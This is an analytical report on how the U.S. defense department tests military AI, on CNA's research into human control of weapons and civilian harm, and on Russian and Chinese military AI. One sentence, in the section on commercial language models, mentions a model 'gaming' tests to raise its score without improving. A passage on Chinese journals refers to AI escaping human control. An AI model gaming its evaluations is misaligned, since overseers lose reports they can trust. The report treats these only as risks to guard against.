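CNA's researchers worked closely with the JAIC to map Russian military AI, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, and the JAIC paid for CNA newsletters on foreign AI. Neither effort involved testing an American system. Pinelis listed "CMU" among the organizations working on how people use AI, but the SEI can't be credited with that work on this evidence because "CMU" could also mean a department on Carnegie Mellon's campus.

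### The 2024 testing frameworks

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI. The office wrote them for testers with no background in machine learning, and hoped the frameworks would get those testers 80 to 90 percent of the way to a good test. The questions in the table are illustrations that use the fence drone from the SEI's practices.

| Framework | What testers examine | A question about the fence drone |
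|---|---|---|
| Model | The model and its data, on several measures | How many people does the classifier miss at night? |
| Systems integration | Functionality, reliability, security, and how well the parts work together | Do alerts still arrive when the flight software is busy? |
| Human systems integration | Whether people can understand the situation, make good decisions and get the system to do what they intend | Does the guard know that the classifier is poor in fog? |
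| Operational | Realistic missions against a realistic adversary | Does the base catch intruders who know the patrol route? |

A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, and it can be very misleading when the thing that matters is rare. Suppose the drone takes 10,000 pictures and 100 of them show a person. A classifier that never reports anyone is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99 percent accurate and useless. Another classifier finds 90 of the 100 people but also raises 300 false alarms. It makes 310 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 96.9 percent. Testers can tell the two apart with a pair of other measures:

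recall = people found / people present = 90 / 100 = 90%

precision = correct alerts / all alerts = 90 / 390 ≈ 23%

The second classifier is better, but it gives the guard 390 pictures to check, which takes 65 minutes at ten seconds each. The guard may no longer be looking carefully by the 350th picture, so testers need the human framework as well.

*Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) contains an early version of that framework, which lists dozens of things to consider. Testers should check whether information arrives in time, whether people understand the system's limits, and whether they have too little or too much work. The list also includes too much or too little trust, awkward handoffs between person and machine, and "off-label" use, meaning uses the designers never intended. It is close to IDA's catalog of teaming measures, but the framework adds little on how to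 measure each item or what result would be good enough.

For operational testing, Pinelis recommended small, frequent trials that build up to the main one. Each trial would stress one part of a mission. Testers would separately assess how the system perceives things, carries out a task and sets goals. Since they can't test everything, they would also check that the system fails gracefully. For example, a drone that loses its camera should return to base and alert the guard that part of the fence is unwatched.

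The CDAO also passed on lessons from its own work with programs. It warned testers that "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system". It expected them to get the split between training and test data wrong at first, so it told them to keep some data in reserve. Without fresh data, a team can't tell whether its model has improved or has only learned the old test, though this advice is easy to ignore when data are scarce.

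### Testing an image model with the shared toolkit

The CDAO started JATIC because many programs wanted the same testing tools and few had the people to build them. The office limited the toolkit to testing models, beginning with those that classify images or find objects in them. Tools for testing models are useful in many missions, while testing a complete system takes more knowledge of each mission.

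The main difficulty was getting tools from different makers to work together. A tester might have pictures from one source, a model from another and a program that adds blur from a third, each using a different data format. The tester would have to write code to translate between them, and rewrite it after replacing any of them. MAITE avoids most of this work by defining five kinds of component and what each must accept and return. Programmers can then replace one model with another that meets the same definition.

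Suppose a tester has to choose between two models that sort pictures of vehicles into tanks, trucks and buses.

| Component | What it does | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies each picture with its correct label and other details | 1,000 pictures from drones, with the time of day |
| DataLoader | Delivers the pictures in batches | 50 at a time |
| Augmentation | Alters a batch | Adds blur like that from a vibrating camera |
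| Model | Returns an answer for each picture | Model A, then model B |
| Metric | Compares the answers with the correct labels | The share of answers that are right |

The tester runs each model on the original pictures and on the blurred ones. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), another part of JATIC, could produce the blur. It imitates the effects of real sensors and can act as a MAITE augmentation, according to NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability*. In this invented case, model A gets 94 percent of the original pictures right but only 71 percent of the blurred ones, while model B gets 91 and 85 percent. A tester who used only clear pictures would choose model A, a bad choice for a drone that vibrates. Hamilton and colleagues demonstrated their library with a similar comparison of two models on clean and altered images.

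Other tools in the kit help explain the result. One flags pictures that may be mislabeled, and another makes saliency maps that show whether model A relies on the tank or on the mud around it. A third puts the results into a PowerPoint report.

Before the test runs, a checking program can confirm that the components fit together, but not that the data has the same meaning in each. If the dataset uses 0 for tanks and 1 for trucks, and a model does the opposite, the components still fit together but the software marks the model's correct answers wrong. The tester would notice such a large error at once. But if the numbers for two rare kinds of truck were swapped, the score might drop by only a point or two, and the tester would probably blame the model.

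MAITE's developers also want others to be able to repeat a test or audit its results, but they acknowledge that they have no standard yet for assembling or recording a whole test. An outside reviewer would need such a record, and would also want some pictures taken with a vibrating camera to check the simulated blur.

### Commercial language models arrive

While the CDAO was building tools for image models, the department was turning to language models. In July 2025 the office gave frontier AI companies contracts worth $200 million, GovCon Wire reported. The CDAO called this a "commercial-first approach" and said it was also giving the military's combatant commands access to many of the latest generative models. That December the department opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI to its whole workforce.

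Hegseth went further in January 2026 with an AI strategy memo, the main one of several he issued that month. It set a goal of making the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and treated slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect AI.

Thirty days is enough to test a language model if the tests already exist. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, but writing good questions takes much longer because experts have to agree on what a sound answer about, say, a fuel convoy would contain. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* criticizes the CDAO for issuing guidelines without a working collection of such tests for military tasks. It counted 8,208 papers on testing language models by 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2 percent concerned defense. CSIS was proposing to build its own collection,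 so it had an interest in finding a gap, and a count of public papers misses any tests the military keeps to itself. Its criticism is still reasonable, because general benchmarks don't cover military tasks.

CSIS also wants studies that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The CDAO had moved in this direction by 2024, when it told testers that generative AI made it even more important to evaluate the person and the machine together. The centers have some of the necessary skills. In *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Defense Analyses offers to design tests of generative AI for specific uses, measure how well people and AI work together, and attack models to find their weaknesses. Government agencies have also sought new tests and a harness to run them on both classified and unclassified networks, according to DefenseScoop. They wanted the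 tests to resist "gaming", in which a developer or model raises the score without the model getting better at the task.

### A common framework by 2027

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the department to assess its AI models in a uniform way. The head of the CDAO leads a team from across the department that must write standards for performance, documentation, testing, security and ethics, and match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the model's use. Other sections of the annual defense authorization act require isolated computing environments for trying out AI and a steering committee on advanced AI.

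| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose the organizations that will lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess every major AI system with it |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team and hand its duties to a successor |

The first deadline passed six months ago, and the second is less than a month away. The department must brief Congress's defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but the law does not require it to publish the briefings.

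A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, is in operational use, and affects an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot for the whole workforce could easily qualify, but a program that recommends targets to 40 analysts would not, however much harm its mistakes could do. The framework's guidelines could still apply to the smaller program, but the department would not have to assess it by 2028.

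The law gives the research centers no role. The team's members come from the department's own offices, and only organizations within the department can lead on particular uses. Those offices can still hire a center. The research under secretary, who is on the team, already oversees work by IDA and the SEI.

There is good reason to bring in one of the centers, because the official who leads the assessments also runs the office that supplies the department with commercial models. By law, the team must enable "rapid development or procurement" as well as evaluate. That official would find it awkward to report that a model already in wide use had failed. A center with no model to sell could run the tests and report the failure, but the CDAO might be paying for its work.

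## What does CNA say about human control and civilian harm?

CNA's research on AI weapons grew out of its studies of how American forces came to attack the wrong people. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski 2022) traces the work to friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which CNA reconstructed from investigation reports, combat-system data and press accounts. CNA then used the same method to study civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. As a result, it already had detailed records of how people decide whom to attack by the time diplomats began debating whether to let machines make those decisions.

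Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as land mines and blinding lasers. By 2018 about two dozen countries wanted a ban. Others wanted some form of human control, and some campaigners held that a person must fire the weapon or activate it for each attack. That March, Larry Lewis, who had written many of CNA's studies of civilian casualties, argued in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA 2018) that this rule would protect civilians less than its supporters hoped.

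Lewis argues that requiring human approval for attacks won't be enough to protect civilians, because people approve mistaken attacks. He says American forces reduced these mistakes in Afghanistan mainly by changing what happened before anyone decided whether to fire. He therefore wants human control throughout the targeting process, including planning, intelligence and the review of past attacks. He thinks governments should judge the process by its results, above all by how often it harms civilians or friendly troops.

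### Attacks that people approved

According to Lewis, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In these cases, the shooters hit their intended targets but had mistaken civilians for combatants. Soldiers also mistook their own side for the enemy, and friendly fire accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003. The table summarizes five of his cases.

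| Place and date | What the shooters believed they saw | What was there | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunar, Afghanistan, May 2011 | Men improving a fighting position, one with a weapon | Girls cutting grass with sickles | One killed, four wounded |
| Afghanistan, February 2010 | A gunman climbing out of a ditch after a firefight | A farmer carrying something | One killed |
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, February 2010 | Three vehicles of fighters on their way to attack | Civilians, including women and children | 23 |
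| Near Basra, Iraq, March 2003 | Vehicles carrying orange rockets | A British unit | One killed, four wounded |
| Nasiriyah, Iraq, March 2003 | Enemy trucks north of a bridge | US Marines | At least ten killed |

In Uruzgan there was plenty of time to think, because a drone crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours as they changed direction, stopped for prayers and ended up 12 kilometers from the American troops. Analysts at another site examined the drone's video and reported children. The troops never learned this because they had no direct link to the analysts and heard only the drone crew's more threatening description. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in the brightly colored clothes that Afghan women often wear.

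Lewis also cites the Patriot shootdown of the Navy F/A-18C in Iraq, but his accounts differ. In the March paper, the operator switched the firing units to operating mode without checking the target's track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a review from that August, Lewis (2018) writes that the system recommended the target and the operator approved it. If the March version is right, nobody approved that particular shot, and supporters of human approval could cite the case as evidence for their view.

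Both versions fit his larger point that people had missed earlier chances to prevent the shootdown. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. An early-warning plane had identified the jet as friendly, but the Patriot operators did not connect that report with the unknown aircraft on their screens.

A collection of incidents can't show how often human approval works, because it leaves out the attacks that someone refused to approve. Suppose officers review 1,000 proposed attacks, 50 of which would hit civilians by mistake. They reject 30 of the 50 and approve the other 20. An analyst who reads only the incident reports will see the 20 attacks that officers wrongly approved but not the 30 they rejected.

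Lewis and Ilachinski describe one such case, in which a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that military convoys often used and suspected them of planting a bomb. Since there was no hurry, the crew moved to get a better view, saw that the two were children and did not fire. Lewis's cases are strong evidence that human approval alone is not enough to protect civilians, but they reveal little about how much protection would be lost without it.

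### What changed in Afghanistan

International commanders in Afghanistan issued several sets of rules between 2005 and 2008, but high-casualty incidents continued. Lewis and Ilachinski blame the military's faulty assumption that civilians were dying because they were near real targets. Rules about bystanders do little when the target itself is a civilian.

In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American count. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, then made protecting civilians a priority. His forces spent more time studying "pattern of life", meaning what people in an area normally do, so they would be less likely to mistake farming or travel for enemy activity. Units placed snipers in advance so they would rely less on air strikes if they came under fire. CNA reviewed casualty data each month, and in January 2011 it warned headquarters that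 several types of operation were becoming more dangerous to civilians. Headquarters changed its procedures, and casualty rates fell again.

Some measures backfired. Soldiers at checkpoints stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt people. Civilian harm then rose, since the soldiers had lost one of their few ways to get a driver's attention. Troops also pointed green lasers at approaching cars as a warning, and some drivers took green to mean "go".

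Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year of the new approach, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it. CNA found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no rise in casualties among friendly troops. This is the best evidence for Lewis's argument, but it comes from comparing two periods of a war in which enemy tactics were also changing. CNA had also helped design the measures it judged successful.

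Lewis draws a similar lesson from drones, which carry good cameras and precise weapons. In one period in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. He blames a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing and overconfidence in the equipment. He limits the finding to that time and setting. Commanders may also have sent drones after harder targets, which a simple comparison of rates would not account for.

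### Judging a weapon by its results

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, says people can control an autonomous weapon at three stages: when they develop it, when they activate it and while it operates. The committee thinks a person would probably still have to approve an attack or be able to stop it. Lewis also includes earlier decisions in human control, such as where to put a Patriot battery and which aircraft routes to keep clear.

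Lewis thinks complying with the law of war is necessary but not enough, and uses self-driving cars as an example. A 2015 study found that they crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, although other drivers were at fault every time. The cars obeyed the rules but did not anticipate people who broke them. That figure came from early cars that had driven little more than a million miles in total, so it is weak evidence about self-driving cars today. The lesson for weapons is still reasonable, because a lawful attack can also kill the wrong person.

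He proposes starting in settings where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish, such as underwater or in missile defense, and moving to harder ones with experience. He argues that if an autonomous weapon proved safer for civilians than soldiers doing the same job, the duty to take feasible precautions might even require armies to use it.

This standard is hard to apply to a new weapon. Reliable casualty rates come only from use in war, after any harm has occurred. A fair comparison also requires that soldiers and machines had similar missions and that someone counted the civilians harmed. A military that investigates few complaints will report a low rate, however many civilians its weapons harm.

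### The case for a human decision on each attack

Supporters of human approval worry that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the David Sparrow of IDA's papers) and other writers describe a gap in responsibility. If a soldier murders a civilian, a court can try the soldier, but a machine can't stand trial, and its programmer and commander may not have foreseen what it would do. In his August review, Lewis replies that commanders would answer for an autonomous weapon as they do for a cruise missile. If it malfunctioned, investigators would hold the decision-maker responsible for any fault he or she could have anticipated.

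That condition weakens his reply. IDA's work on testing suggests that people often can't anticipate the faults of a learning system, and Lewis himself warns that such systems can be unpredictable. But human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either. Under the law of war, only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes, so the honest mistakes in Lewis's cases would not qualify.

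Many opponents also hold that a person's death should not result from a machine's calculation, however accurate the machine is. They consider such a death an affront to human dignity because nobody weighed the victim's life. Human Rights Watch has cited a 2013 survey in which 68 percent of Americans with an opinion, and 73 percent of active-duty military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Lewis points out that people also feared telephones and computers when they were new, and he doubts that polls are a sound basis for international law. He is right about polls, but the objection doesn't depend on them, and no casualty rate can refute it. His March paper leaves the moral question open.

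Approval can also become a formality if software suggests targets faster than an officer can examine them, because the officer may approve nearly all of them. Lewis could cite this as further evidence that approval is not enough. His opponents could answer that the officer needs more time and better information, which Lewis's own reforms in Afghanistan also provided.

The two positions are easier to combine than the debate suggests. In a case like Uruzgan, where the drone crew watched for hours, requiring a careful human decision has little downside, and someone who had known about the children might have stopped the attack. When there are only seconds to stop an incoming missile, human approval adds much less, and the decisions that matter are where to place the system and when to switch it on. Lewis gives good reasons to add controls earlier in the process, but not to remove final human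 approval.

### Four fears about military AI

Lewis's August review considers four common fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell combatants from civilians. He judges the military risk from all four to be low. He argues that some of the fears are based on technology that did not exist, and that others leave out the orders, training and laws that govern any weapon.

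He dismisses the fear of world-ending AI because it depends on "general AI", which can handle many kinds of problem, while all systems at the time were "narrow", or limited to specific tasks. He cites a researcher's estimate that general AI was 50 to 250 years away. That estimate now looks far too long, since a single AI model can write software, prove theorems and plan its own work. This also affects his answer on accountability, because his claim that there is no gap in responsibility is about narrow AI.

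The argument that autonomous weapons are already unlawful often rests on the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war from 1899. It protects people in cases no treaty covers by appealing to custom, the "laws of humanity" and public conscience. Governments disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. Lewis thinks public conscience should mean more than the result of a poll, and favors an open debate in which each side must give evidence.

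Lewis says that whether a weapon can tell combatants from civilians depends on the setting. Its software may easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner, yet fail to distinguish an insurgent without a uniform from a resident who carries a gun for protection. He would therefore certify each weapon only for settings where it works. Sparrow had argued that a weapon should make no mistakes at all, but Lewis prefers a test from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who ask whether the machine poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would.

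The review's warning about "signature strikes" has held up better than its forecast. In these strikes in Pakistan, American drones attacked people whose behavior resembled that of militants, without knowing who they were. Some of the dead were hostages. Lewis feared that machine learning would make such decisions harder to examine, because an officer might see only that a program had matched someone to a pattern. He wanted policy to rule out using AI for such strikes.

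### A safety plan for the Navy

A year later, *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019) gave the Navy a plan for managing these risks. Lewis complained that the Pentagon was treating safety as "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The Pentagon was drafting ethical principles and looking for ethicists, but preventing accidental attacks also takes engineers and people with operational experience.

The plan names bias, unpredictable behavior and tampering as general risks of AI. Lewis recommended that the Navy work with companies and universities, since they knew far more about these risks than it did. For software that advises people, he recommended repeated experiments with crews, using detailed data instead of an observer's general impression.

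The plan lists nine ways to reduce the risk that autonomous weapons attack the wrong target. Lewis illustrates some of them with the example of defending a port. The table extends his example to all nine, with invented details.

| Measure | Example for uncrewed boats guarding a port |
|---|---|
| Shape the surroundings | Mark a wide zone that civilian vessels must avoid |
| Change the plan of operations | Station the boats far enough out to leave time for warnings |
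| Change the design | Add loudspeakers and a way to disable a vessel without sinking it |
| Keep track of who is where | Follow each vessel from the harbor entrance |
| Match the autonomy to the threat | Require approval in normal times, allow automatic fire against incoming missiles |
| Supervise | Let an operator watch the boats and cancel an attack |
| Limit the weapon's effects | Use small weapons and never fire toward the town |
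| Accept risk to the machine | Send a boat closer to look before it fires |
| Prepare for lost contact | Have the boats return to base if an enemy jams their radios |

Accepting risk to the machine is the measure that makes the most use of autonomy. Soldiers sometimes shoot civilians because waiting to confirm a threat could get them killed. An uncrewed boat can wait, and if the threat turns out to be real, the Navy loses only the boat.

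Some of the other measures would weaken the defense. If the boats go home whenever someone jams their radios, an attacker can clear the harbor with a jammer. Lewis argues that safety and effectiveness often improve together, and cites special operations forces in Afghanistan that harmed fewer civilians and completed more missions after they improved their targeting. The same errors had been causing both the civilian harm and the failed missions there, but the Navy would have to choose between protecting civilians and defending the harbor when the boats' radios are jammed.

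### A checklist of 565 questions

Ethical principles such as "responsible" and "traceable" are too vague to put in a contract. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the Office of Naval Research, collects concerns from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It turns these concerns into 565 questions under 13 headings. The table shows six of the headings with illustrative questions, which are not in CNA's own wording.

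| Heading | What it covers | Illustrative question for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of legal accountability | A person is answerable for the system at all times | Who is responsible while one unit hands the drone to another? |
| Command and control | People keep control and can deactivate a system that misbehaves | Can the operator still stop the drone if its main radio fails? |
| Protected persons and objects | The system can recognize what it must not attack | Does it recognize a red crescent in an infrared image? |
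| Operational audit logs | Investigators can reconstruct what happened | Does it save the images that led to each attack? |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Tests resemble the expected conditions | Did testers include crowds and bad weather? |
| Mission duration and extent | A longer or wider mission does not invalidate earlier judgments | Does someone reassess the risk if the drone enters a new district? |

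The remaining headings cover common terminology, adjustable autonomy, whether a mission needs autonomy at all, records from development, human-machine teaming, training, and civil rights. A program office can rewrite a question as a requirement, such as "the drone shall save the images that led to each attack", and a commander can use the questions as a checklist before a mission. Stumborg and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to make such requirements mandatory and to publish as much of the list as possible.

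This work is useful because an engineer can test whether a drone saves its images but not whether it is "traceable". Other questions are harder to convert, because a contract that requires a screen to show the operator certain information still can't require the operator to use good judgment. Hurried staff may also tick off the 565 items without considering each one. According to Stumborg and colleagues, no weapon had yet been submitted for the senior review under Directive 3000.09, so there was no approved weapon to check the list against.

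### Using AI to protect civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski then asked how AI could prevent civilian casualties. They drew on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians, in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) reports that each incident followed at least one of 12 pathways, and that AI could at least partly reduce the harm from all 12.

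The pathways fall into two broad groups, misidentification and collateral damage. In collateral damage, the target is real but the attack also harms civilians. The table lists several common causes and the uses of AI that CNA suggests for each.

| How civilians come to harm | What AI might do |
|---|---|
| Their appearance or behavior seems threatening | Build a fuller picture of normal civilian life in the area |
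| Observers confuse them with a combatant they were tracking | Warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the original one |
| They enter a building after planners have estimated the danger to civilians | Compare old and new images and point out changes, such as extra cars |
| They walk into the area just before the attack | Watch the edges of the scene while the operator concentrates on the target |
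| Forces overlook the symbol on a hospital | Recognize the symbol and alert the operator |
| The attack cuts off their water or electricity | Trace what else depends on the bridge or building |

The last row comes from a real problem in Raqqa, Syria, where an American-led coalition destroyed a bridge that carried the city's main water pipe. No civilian deaths were reported, but an estimated 200,000 people lost their supply of safe water.

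Lewis and Ilachinski drew up a grid of 26 protective measures and 33 types of AI application, then used their judgment to mark the combinations that seemed useful. Each measure got about seven marks on average. They acknowledge that others might dispute individual marks, and a mark doesn't mean that anyone has built or tested the tool. The main exception is recognizing protected symbols, which they say the Australian military had already tried in field experiments.

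### Mistaking an aid worker for a bomber

On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone struck a car and killed ten civilians, including children. The military believed the driver was a suicide bomber, but he worked for an aid organization. Lewis and Ilachinski use the case to examine both this misidentification and the separate failure to notice the family in the courtyard.

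The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organization's office that day. When the military studies a suspect's movements, it counts visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence of a threat. But it had no procedure for noticing visits to places that suggest someone is harmless, such as an aid office. Lewis and Ilachinski propose AI that would help the military understand civilian life in this way. A second program could have watched for people entering the courtyard, and a third could have paused the attack if anyone was detected.

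A hypothetical example shows how much the picture of civilian life might help. Suppose one of 5,000 cars in a city carries a bomb. A program flags that car, but it also flags 0.5 percent of the others, or 25 cars with innocent drivers, so only one in 26 flagged cars is dangerous. Suppose a check for visits to clinics, schools and aid offices then clears 80 percent of the innocent drivers and never clears the bomber. Five innocent drivers remain, so one in six of the cars still flagged is dangerous, and an attack on any of them would still probably kill an innocent driver. A bomber who learned about the check could also evade it by stopping at a clinic.

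The check would need current information about where civilians live and work. In 2023 CNA described a system that the US Agency for International Development was developing to let aid groups securely share their locations with militaries. The government closed the agency as a separate organization in July 2025.

### Could faster targeting cancel the gain?

The incidents CNA studied can show how civilians were harmed, but not how many of them AI would have saved. The records omit unreported harm, and Lewis and Ilachinski concede that military tracking was far from perfect. Most of the evidence comes from wars against insurgents, in which American forces often had time to watch a target. A war between large armies would leave less time and probably produce different mistakes.

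The incidents also can't show what happens when AI increases the number of attacks. CNA measures risk as the share of strikes that harm civilians, so the total depends on the number of strikes as well:

harmful strikes = number of strikes × share that harm civilians

Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and ten of them harm civilians. AI warnings cut the share from 10 percent to 5 percent, but other AI tools find targets so quickly that the force carries out 300 strikes. Fifteen strikes now harm civilians, 50 percent more than before, even though each strike is less likely to do so. In this example, doubling the number of strikes is enough to cancel the gain. Faster targeting might also shorten a war or replace heavier bombardment, which would count in its favor, but CNA's data can't show whether it would do so either.

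Speed can also weaken protective measures. One of CNA's main recommendations is "tactical patience", which means taking time to check a target when the situation allows. Evidence from Gaza suggests that this becomes harder when software supplies the targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. Its anonymous sources put the program's error rate at about 10 percent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is accurate, a person approved each attack but sometimes had almost no chance to catch a mistake.

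### Who keeps the lessons?

Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Militaries also forget what they have learned. American forces in Iraq changed their checkpoint procedures in 2005 after shooting many civilians who had not understood warnings, but according to CNA the changes did not carry over to Afghanistan, where troops faced the same problem.

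In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm that was supposed to prevent such lapses. The plan set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to gather lessons and help commands apply them. In early 2025, under new leadership, the department moved to close the center and the civilian-harm policy office. A command can still study its own incidents, as the headquarters in Afghanistan did with CNA's help. But without a central office to pass on the lessons, the next command may have to find out for itself that warning shots save lives or that a drone crew has failed to mention children.

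## What has CNA found about Russian and Chinese military AI?

CNA also studies AI in the Russian and Chinese armed forces. Its analysts used investigation files and combat data to reconstruct American units' mistakes, but they can't do the same for Russian and Chinese forces, so they work from open sources, which anyone who reads the language can obtain. Their findings bear on the common argument that the United States should field military AI quickly because Russia and China will tolerate less reliable machines than it does.

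### Learning about a military from what it publishes

For *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), its study for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CNA's Russia team spent a year reading Russian-language laws, official statements, company product descriptions, conference papers and professional military journals. The team also wrote more than 20 newsletters, one every two weeks, which helped it work out which organizations mattered. It relied heavily on official documents to describe the government, but more on Russian news reports to describe the military. Many Russians who write about AI don't understand it well, so the team asked CNA's own AI specialists to explain the technical meaning of some reports.

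CNA started a similar newsletter on China, the *China AI and Autonomy Report*, in November 2021. Much of the first issue covered the Zhuhai Airshow, where Chinese companies exhibit new weapons. CNA does not name a sponsor in its description of the newsletter.

Each kind of source invites its own mistakes.

| Source | What analysts can learn | A mistake they might make |
|---|---|---|
| Military journals | Which problems officers and engineers are working on | Treating one author's proposal as doctrine |
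| Official speeches | What leaders want | Treating a goal as an existing capability |
| Exhibitions and parades | What companies hope to sell and governments want others to see | Treating a display model as a fielded weapon |
| Procurement requests | What military units have asked for, and how soon | Assuming that a company delivered it and that it worked |
| News reports | Which equipment took part in an exercise | Accepting a reporter's use of the term "AI" |

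In December 2019 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, said his ministry had built a system to predict wars. Officials would enter the numbers of ships, aircraft and missiles in past conflicts, such as the one in Yugoslavia, and the system would act as an "alarm clock" when similar forces gathered elsewhere. CNA found little public information about how the system coded past wars or learned from them. It also noted that American researchers were still struggling to get software to recognize complicated events.

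People use the term "AI" loosely, as in the case of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. One Russian report suggested that it had complex algorithms for following the sea floor. CNA noted that path planning is an old technique in robotics and that crossing an ocean is fairly simple unless the drone stays very close to the bottom. CNA could not tell whether Poseidon used any machine learning.

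Analysts can also mistake a lack of discussion in their sources for a lack of interest. For the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025 in 16 journals with links to the Chinese military. They found little attention to AI that escapes human control or to the risk of escalation. But Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found both subjects in military theory articles that the newspaper PLA Daily published in 2023. Chinese officers may have lost interest in these dangers within a year or two, but it is at least as likely that the studies differ because they drew on different publications.

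Procurement requests show more directly what military units want. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Their collection excludes classified requests, and they found no requests for major weapons. They quote requests without citing them individually because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so readers can't easily check the quotations. In October 2025, Reuters similarly could not verify all the Chinese military tenders in another study, by the Jamestown Foundation, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

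### Russia before the war

The 2021 study described a Russian government that considered AI essential to military power but lacked the workforce and private industry to lead in it. State-owned companies ran much of Russia's AI development, and a large share of the money came from the federal budget. Some Russians feared that this dependence on the state discouraged companies from taking technical risks. Skilled people kept leaving for better-paid jobs abroad. Russia had substantial agreements with Huawei of China and Samsung of South Korea, but few other foreign partners of that size.

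Russian officers particularly wanted AI to sort information and speed up command. In the 2008 war with Georgia, their forces had struggled to find out what was happening on the battlefield. By 2021 they were connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons through automated control systems. In a June 2019 exercise in Crimea, one of these systems linked air defense batteries, aircraft and Black Sea forces against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. People still operated it, but the defense ministry expected a later version to find targets and assign missile strikes without them.

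Russian military writers disagreed about whether that was wise. A common view was that an operator must stay involved in decisions to prevent unintended consequences. Others thought fully autonomous warfare was inevitable, partly because they believed the United States was moving toward it.

The same question arises with nuclear weapons. Russian planners fear that an American first strike could destroy so many of their missiles that American defenses could stop most of the rest. They want AI to help detect an attack sooner and plan a response. Russia is believed to keep a Soviet system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", which can order a retaliatory launch if an attack has incapacitated the country's leaders. CNA describes Perimeter as probably semi-automatic. Leaders switch it on during a crisis, and a human crew is supposed to check the sensor readings against the authority it has received.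 In early 2021, writers in the Russian General Staff's journal also wanted AI to analyze the situation but people to make the final decision on nuclear use.

Those authors cited a 2019 essay titled "America Needs a Dead Hand" as evidence of American thinking, but did not mention that the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had publicly rejected its argument the same year. A Russian officer who relied on their article could have concluded that the Pentagon was more willing to automate nuclear war than it was. American analysts could easily make the same mistake when they write about Russia.

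### What happened in Ukraine

In September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CNA's analysts looked back at their study. They had found no evidence in open sources that Russian forces were using AI there, but noted that such use is hard to detect because AI usually has no visible signs. Russia was short of long-range combat drones and seemed to be turning to Iran for them. It had sent a few mine-clearing robots but lacked armed ground robots and uncrewed boats. Both Russian and Ukrainian troops widely used small commercial drones.

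Sanctions and the war had also worsened the weaknesses that CNA identified in 2021. More technology workers were leaving Russia, Samsung and MIT had ended their partnerships, and Huawei had partly withdrawn. The government responded with a new AI department in the defense ministry, a national AI center and about $16.5 million for AI training. CNA called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak".

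That forecast was only partly right. CNA expected Russian companies to use Chinese suppliers, and they did. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, describes how Chinese state-owned firms provided semiconductors, radars and sensors for Russian weapons production. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. The drone's computer combined a Chinese board with a module from the American company Nvidia.

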